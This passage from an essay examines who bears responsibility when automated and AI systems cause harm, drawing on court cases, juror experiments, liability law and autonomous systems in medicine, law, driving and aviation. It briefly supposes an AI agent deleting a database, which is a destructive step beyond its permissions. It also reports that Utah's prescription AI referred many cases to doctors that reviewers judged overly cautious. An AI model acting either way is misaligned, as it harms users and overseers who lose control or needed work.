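One difficulty in applying these rules to a machine is that regulators cannot discipline it and patients cannot sue it, as they could a careless junior doctor. Its share of the responsibility therefore has to go to someone else. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported around 2020 that courts in Britain and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Radiologists were divided in a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, with 41 per cent expecting the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's error and 41 per cent preferring to share it with the manufacturer.

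### Matthias's gap and Elish's crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and influence its behaviour. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually could, so the manufacturer is responsible if it fails in normal use and the operator is responsible for ignoring the instructions. But a learning machine follows rules it has formed from experience, so its manufacturer can't fully predict what it will do and its operator can't look this up in the instructions. Matthias concluded that neither has enough control to deserve the blame. He didn't think it was realistic for society to refuse to use such machines.

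Matthias's argument is convincing for a particular output but much less so for the decision to use the machine. A hospital can't predict which tumours a program will miss, but it can measure how many the program misses and decide whether that is acceptable. If the hospital never measures this, it deserves blame, even though nobody could have foreseen which patient would suffer. Scan-reading software also often doesn't change between updates, so its maker has more control than Matthias assumed.

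In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply a similar argument to AI agents. No single person controls every step that leads to a failure, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law is designed for a traceable sequence of human decisions. But they also insist that when an agent deletes a database, people chose its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. On their account, many people are partly responsible, and the difficulty is deciding how much responsibility each person bears.

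In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator, who may have had very little control, takes the blame for an automated system's failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447.

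Matthias's account of who could fairly be blamed is compatible with Elish's account of who usually is blamed. When responsibility is unclear, it is easy to blame the last person who could have operated the controls.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied to Matthias in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They deny that control requires predicting each action. In their account, people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions:

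- **Tracking:** the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts that she may have to answer for its effects.

Software that clears normal chest scans would satisfy tracking if it reliably passed on the kinds of scan that doctors think a person should see. It would satisfy tracing if, for example, the head of radiology knew what sort of tumour the software tends to miss and had agreed to answer for using it anyway, even if she didn't see each scan.

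This is a good answer to the claim that a gap is unavoidable. It helps less after an accident with a system that met neither condition, though the people who put that system into use can at least be blamed for doing so. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and a patient, a doctor and a hospital manager may want the software to respond to different reasons.

### The Uber test-car death

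On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed, but she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when the computer was driving. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Some months earlier, Uber had also replaced its two-person crews with single operators. It could have checked recordings to see whether operators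 were paying attention, but it rarely did.

The safety board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety management had contributed. In 2019, a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of her death, and no court found the company at fault.

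This case shows little sign of Matthias's responsibility gap. The software's behaviour may have surprised Uber's engineers, but identifiable people chose to disable the brakes, delay the alert and leave one person alone in the car. Elish's account fits better, since the only person convicted was the one closest to the crash. But Vasquez bore some responsibility too. The safety board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber should have expected a lone operator's attention to lapse on a monotonous drive, but that hardly excuses Vasquez for watching a television show.

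In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracking failed because the software didn't respond properly to a person in the road. Tracing leads to both Vasquez and the managers who decided how she would work, but the criminal case dealt only with her.

### Airbus and Air France in court

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its crew failed to recover from a stall, and the courts eventually blamed Airbus and Air France. Investigating judges dropped the criminal case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

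The 2023 court had found some careless errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). It acquitted the companies of the crime but recognised their civil liability, as Bir (2026) notes. The appeal court's own summary, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

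- The cockpit display didn't show a general message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds. The court thought Airbus should have provided one after the earliest incidents in which all three airspeed probes were affected.
- Airbus hadn't introduced a suitable procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts thought the aircraft could still have been saved at 35,000 feet.
- It classed the probe failure as "major" instead of "hazardous". The higher class would have allowed regulators to order changes to procedures and training, or the aircraft to be grounded.
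- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about the risk of ice in the probes.

Air France had not trained its crews for this situation. It had also failed to learn from the reports of crews who had encountered the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths.

Under French law, a company can be guilty of manslaughter if its ordinary negligence contributed indirectly to a death, but an individual who contributed indirectly must have committed a more serious fault. This may help explain why the court convicted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash but no managers. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash, was outraged that no executive had been held accountable, according to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*.

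ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that nothing could be held against the pilots, although the court didn't rule out that they had made errors. Airbus had argued that pilot errors broke the chain of causes between its conduct and the crash. The court saw them as part of that chain, because the companies had left the pilots unprepared for an extremely complex failure.

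This reasoning is persuasive about blame, but harder to accept if "solely" also refers to causation, because the copilot's handling contributed and other crews had survived the same fault. Their success doesn't show that the training was adequate, though, since some crews will cope with a fault nobody prepared them for.

Elish had cited this crash as an example of pilots absorbing the blame, and the ruling shows that a court can reverse that outcome. The ruling came 17 years after the crash, and the fines equal only a few minutes of either company's revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026).

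The conviction isn't final, as both companies have announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Air France noted that its criminal liability had already been dismissed twice, according to dpa-AFX (2026), and Airbus wants a review of the legal questions. The court rules on points of law, so it won't reconsider what happened in the cockpit, but it could decide that the appeal court applied the wrong test of causation or negligence.

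### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, to punish and deter, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This brought Tesla's total to $242.6 million.

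The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't meant for, checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and designed the automatic brakes to respond only to objects in the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention.

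McGee's use of the accelerator strongly supports Tesla's case, because he was overriding part of the system he was supposed to supervise. But a manufacturer that sells a system under the name Autopilot can foresee that some drivers will rely on it too much. The jury seems to have accepted both points. Its verdict doesn't fit Matthias's argument, since the jury identified human choices on both sides. It assigned most, but not all, of the fault to McGee.

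The result might have been different if McGee had been the one injured. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a driver who was two-thirds at fault would recover nothing from the manufacturer in most states. In those states, a company can be partly at fault for a crash and owe nothing to the person who was supervising its machine.

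Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and in November Tesla was still urging a federal appeals court to do so (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla argues that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against the company. If the court upheld the verdict but accepted that limit, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $170 million. Tesla also says that such verdicts discourage safety improvements, but an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

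### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. In one case, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

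Jurors see a biased selection of cases, which may make the warning a radiologist dismissed seem clearer than it was. Suppose the software flags 100 scans, of which ten show a bleed. If the radiologist rightly dismisses 90 warnings and wrongly dismisses one, only that one can lead to a lawsuit, so jurors see only a case in which the software was right. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

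Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how the same team then tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that a radiologist had missed a bleed the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought she had failed in her duty if she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 per cent if she had looked at it both before and after the warning.

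A hospital might adopt double reading for this reason alone. But forming a view first didn't make people more accurate in the heart-sound trial, so the procedure could protect a hospital from lawsuits without improving its diagnoses.

The treatment matters too. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the dose the doctor gave or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings of 1,202 American adults.

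| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Agreeing with the AI mattered to these participants at least as much as following ordinary practice. A sample of 248 German physicians, standing in for the court-appointed experts German judges rely on, rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31.

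These differences are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The participants also didn't hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors. Still, the experiments all suggest that a doctor who overrules a machine takes a greater legal risk than one who agrees with it. This risk is similar to the employer penalties for overruling that undermine supervision, but it comes from the courts. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, warns that patients will undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

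### How responsible supervisors feel

Faas and colleagues studied supervisors' own views of their responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI disabled those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

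Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups, so participants with one option didn't simply shift responsibility to the developer.

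Only the people whom the AI left with one option made better decisions, because in the first nine emergencies that option was the right one. People left with two options kept their sense of responsibility, but their accuracy didn't improve. If the AI can reliably pick the one safe action, it isn't obvious why a person should have to confirm it.

People can also feel responsible for an accident they could not have prevented. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, yet participants with six options felt more responsible for it than those with one. Although the participants were amateurs and no real drone crashed, the result suggests how a supervisor might accept blame she doesn't deserve. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices", which make a person look responsible without giving her real influence.

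### Product liability, manufacturers' promises and insurance

The European Union has made it easier to claim from the company that made the machine. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The main changes for AI are:

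- Software, including AI, counts as a product. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.
- A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

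These rules answer Matthias on compensation, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it neither intended nor foresaw. Countries may still let manufacturers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Payment also doesn't settle who deserves blame or who owes the victim an explanation.

A supervisor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If defective software and a careless radiologist both contribute to a patient's injury, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. In the Benavides case, however, Tesla owed only its own share.

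The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data. It wouldn't help a company that lost a lawsuit or made a bad investment because of faulty AI advice. Such a company would still depend on contracts and ordinary negligence law. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove but withdrew the proposal, as Medsker and Virmani note.

Some manufacturers have accepted liability voluntarily. Volvo promised in 2015 to take full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz later made a more limited commitment for a system that drove in slow motorway traffic, provided that the driver took over when asked. The maker of a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review carries malpractice insurance for it. These companies chose narrow tasks in which they could measure the risk and the supervisor had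 little left to do. Makers of general office software promise less. Microsoft, for example, has offered since 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces, but that offer wouldn't cover a lawyer who filed an invented case.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a similar division into law. Once its rules take effect, the person in the driving seat won't be guilty of a driving offence for how an approved self-driving car drives itself. She must still take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, so she remains responsible for the part of the job she can control.

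Some insurers are seeking to limit their cover for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies that exclude harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them. Other insurers, including Munich Re, sell policies that cover AI errors.

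Insurers worry about many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 through an AI error. It expects to pay about $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed $13 million. If every firm uses the same model and it fails all of them together, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion, which could ruin it.

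An exclusion gives a firm a stronger reason to check the machine's work, because the firm has to pay for any error itself. But wording as broad as W. R. Berkley's could leave even a firm that checked carefully without cover. If the firm is too small to pay, its client bears the loss.

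## Where no person reviews the individual case

Clients and patients are most exposed to a machine's errors when nobody checks its work before it takes effect. Some systems already work without this check, or are being prepared to, mostly on narrow tasks.

| System | What it may do without a professional's approval | When it is unsure | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs | Staff retake the photographs or refer the patient to a specialist | Its maker, for the diagnosis |
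| ChestLink | Report a chest X-ray as normal | A radiologist reads the X-ray | The maker for defects, the hospital for how it uses the software |
| Doctronic's renewal system | Nothing yet; in later phases, renew prescriptions | A doctor decides | Doctronic |
| Garfield | Prepare letters and claims over small debts, which the client approves | The client or a solicitor can correct the draft | The firm's named solicitors |
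| Waymo's taxis | Drive passengers within set areas | Remote staff advise, or the car stops | Waymo |
| Garmin Autoland | Land a small aircraft in an emergency | Nobody on the ground can take over | The maker for defects, the pilot for the rest of the flight |
| Knight Capital's trading software (2012) | Send share orders | It kept trading | Knight |

The evidence behind these permissions ranges from a clinical trial to a regulator's review of a firm's procedures.

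### Setting limits before the first case

LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, is software that checks photographs of a patient's eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic worker takes the photographs, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. In April 2018 it became the first AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to detect the disease autonomously, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*.

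The FDA had evidence from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the researchers had set in advance. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find 87 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy or mildly affected patients, so roughly half of its referrals would be unnecessary.

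The software misses 13 in 100 cases, and nobody checks its results. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly missed more, finding only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. The comparison is loose because those studies involved other patients. The software also found 97.6 per cent of the patients who needed immediate evaluation. The disease usually develops slowly, and a patient who returns each year has another chance of having it detected, though the software may make the same mistake on the same eye.

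In the trial, the software could assess 96.1 per cent of participants. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later comparison with eye specialists, found lower sensitivity and specificity once the researchers counted patients with missing or unreadable photographs. Sending such a patient to a specialist takes up an appointment. If the patient never goes, any disease stays undetected, as it would if the software had missed it.

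ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a narrower task. It reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal and its confidence is high. Radiologists read the rest. Oxipit obtained European certification for the software in 2022. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at 1 to 20 per cent, so software that cleared most of the normal ones could save radiologists a lot of reading.

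Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software flagged 99.1 per cent of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. The radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3 per cent, although radiologists may leave out findings that are already known or unimportant. ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists less than a tenth of their reading.

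These figures also imply that the software cleared about ten abnormal X-rays, or one in 13 of those it cleared. That proportion is high because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays. If only 5 per cent of X-rays were abnormal and the software performed equally well, about one in 600 cleared X-rays would be abnormal. A hospital therefore has to test the software on its own patients before deciding which patients the software may clear.

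It is harder to test how software handles rare conditions. ChestEye, a related Oxipit product, recognises 75 conditions that cover 90 per cent of diagnoses, according to *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*. Software like this should refuse to clear an X-ray showing anything outside its list, but a test with few such X-rays can't show how reliably it does so. In April 2026, Nash, Vaz and colleagues were still asking, in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, whether Britain could let AI report normal X-rays without human review.

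Garfield, an AI-based law firm, limits its system to claims for unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025 to help businesses in England and Wales recover these debts. The system drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents, and the client has to approve each step before the firm takes it.

The regulator examined how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, but didn't require anything like a clinical trial. The firm's named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. At the launch, co-founder Philip Young said he was checking all the output and planned to move to checking samples.

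Once he does, the client's approval may be the only check on most documents. A client who is a plumber, for example, knows whether a customer has paid, but probably not whether the claim form meets the court's requirements. Clients can therefore catch a wrong amount more easily than a legal mistake. At least with small debts, the loss from a mistake is usually limited.

### Moving from every case to a sample

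Utah is trying to withdraw human review in stages. Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe there, but the state can suspend such rules while it tests an AI product. Utah made an agreement with the company Doctronic in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a treatment or change a dose. The original list of 192 drugs included antidepressants and blood thinners but no controlled substances.

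Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine or its label. The system compares the details with a pharmacy database and then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds conflicting information or a safety concern, a doctor takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

In October 2026, Utah began a second trial with Nolla Health, whose app chooses among eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the trial's stages.

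| Phase | Doctronic's agreement | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes out, for the first 250 patients. | A doctor reviews every prescription before it goes out, for the first 100 patients. |
| 2 | A doctor reviews every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients. | A doctor reviews prescriptions weekly afterwards, for the next 400 patients. |
| 3 | Doctors review 5 to 10 per cent each month. | A doctor reviews at least 10 per cent each month. |

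Accounts of Doctronic's phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would make the first phase much longer. The company plans to check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that the trial hadn't reached that phase by October and a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

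In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of these.

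The 97 per cent figure favours the AI because the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had objected to. If doctors were evenly split on whether a renewal was safe, it would still count as appropriate in three cases out of four, because the first doctor would approve it half the time and the second would approve it in half of the remaining cases. Nolla must reach at least 95 per cent agreement with its reviewers before it can move to the next phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic would miss that target with its 91 per cent figure but meet it with its 97 per cent figure.

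Some disagreement between reviewers and the AI is normal. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

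However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and, like the doctors who reviewed interviews by Google's AMIE, relied on information the AI had collected. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the medical board, says he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. For instance, a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could be more informative if the evaluators question some patients directly.

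The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had been agreed, and complained about this in a letter calling for the trial to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Utah has since removed at least one drug from the list. Nolla met the board before its own trial began.

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and injured patients can still sue. But each renewal carries the name of a doctor who may never have dealt with the patient and who, in the later phases, would not check the renewal. The state has agreed not to discipline that doctor merely for being named.

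*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that Doctronic's terms of use disclaimed liability. According to Medical Economics, however, the company has malpractice insurance for the AI. State officials have since listed clearer liability terms among the changes to the trial.

### Handling exceptions from a distance

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and opened the service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. California first issued permits for tests with and without a safety driver, then in 2023 let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Regulators made these decisions before most of today's safety data existed.

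Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo's safety dashboard lists 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. Because chance can strongly affect so small a count, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82 and 99 per cent, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

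That is strong evidence for the places where the cars drive. Waymo produced the analysis, but the research has gone through peer review and the company reports its crashes to federal authorities, according to Quartz (2026). The cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so we can infer little from the figures about driving on a country road in snow. We can also infer little about deaths, because Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, and ordinary drivers would have had only two or three over the same distance.

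When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a situation, it sends remote staff camera images and a question, such as whether a road is closed. The staff answer or suggest a route but don't steer the car, and the software decides whether to use the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars.

This arrangement depends on few cars needing help at once. If 300 cars sent a request at the same moment, 230 would have to wait. Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service and later changed the software so that cars would need less confirmation.

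The remote staff can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus had its warning signals on. A remote worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The software had already made similar mistakes by itself. Austin's school district had recorded about twenty illegal passes, mostly on bus cameras, and Waymo had issued a software recall in December 2025. The fault hadn't shown up in injury statistics because nobody had been hurt.

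For years, it was unclear who had to pay a driverless car's traffic fine in California. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company.

Garmin's Autoland takes over an aircraft when no pilot can fly it. A passenger can activate the system with a button, or it activates itself if it detects that the pilot isn't responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops the engine. It can't follow a controller's spoken instructions, so controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its way.

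The FAA first approved Autoland in 2020, for one model of small aircraft. The FAA relied on engineering analysis and test flights because there had been no real emergencies to study. Autoland didn't need to land as well as a healthy pilot, because without it the passengers would have had nobody able to land the aircraft. This makes it easier to justify than an autopilot that replaces a working crew.

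Autoland's first reported emergency use, also on 20 December 2025, didn't fit that description. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system activated automatically and landed the plane safely near Denver. It broadcast by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system in control. The pilots could have switched it off at any time. The landing is encouraging, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the system would fail.

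### Deciding when to switch a system off

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new software for sending share orders, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. Nobody had to check the installation. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), orders sent to the eighth server activated an old program that no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. It made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

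Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. When staff tried to fix the problem during trading, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old program on those servers too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a correct diagnosis after 15 minutes would still have come after $150 million in losses. Nobody could have approved four million trades individually. Knight needed an automatic limit that stopped trading and a rule that let staff shut everything down before they knew the cause. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. Knight bore the loss and, after merging with a competitor, paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 for inadequate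 controls.

Stopping would have been safe for Knight, which would have lost only some business. In other cases, stopping can endanger people. A taxi that stops in a junction can block an ambulance, and a patient whose renewal system shuts down may run out of medicine. Nobody can safely switch off Autoland in the air unless someone else can fly the plane. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide beforehand what should happen after it stops, and who can order it to stop without first proving what went wrong.

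Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, but the agreement sets no figures for its benchmarks, such as how often doctors must agree with the AI. Nolla's target is more useful because officials and the company will find it harder to explain away a bad result if they have already agreed on what counts as one. Nolla also can't advance if its AI misses even one case where a patient shouldn't have received the drug.

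### Errors people add and errors tests miss

Human review can do harm even when the reviewer is trying to be careful, so the rule for when review is worthwhile subtracts the harm that wrong corrections cause. Knight's engineers spread the fault, and the remote worker in Austin gave a wrong answer. In Utah, the first doctor objected to 9 per cent of the recommended renewals, and the second usually disagreed with the objection. If the second doctor was right, most of those objections would only have delayed treatment, which can harm patients who run out of medicine.

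The opposite concern is that a system can pass its tests and then fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. If a system makes no serious error in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). For Doctronic's first 250 patients, that limit is 1.2 per cent. For all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it is 0.24 per cent, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 patients.

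Even this assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that reviewers recognise every serious error, and neither is certain. People who sign up early for an online service may be younger or healthier than those who join later. A new drug interaction or software update would also make the old results less relevant.

As in document review, auditing a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 5,000 prescriptions in a month and makes five dangerous mistakes. A random 10 per cent sample has only about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Auditors could improve the odds by checking every renewal of a blood thinner and only a few renewals of vitamin supplements. They could also follow up on patients who later go to hospital, which may reveal mistakes that looked harmless at the time.

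The evidence for removing human review of individual cases is strongest when the task is narrow and stable, exceptions are easy to recognise, and there is time to correct mistakes. LumineticsCore meets these conditions fairly well. Waymo's record is impressive in the cities where it operates, although the San Francisco power cut showed that many exceptions can occur at once. The evidence from Utah is weaker for now. Reviewing every vitamin renewal may soon waste doctors' time, but five months of agreement between an AI and its maker's own doctors isn't enough to justify ending review for blood thinners.
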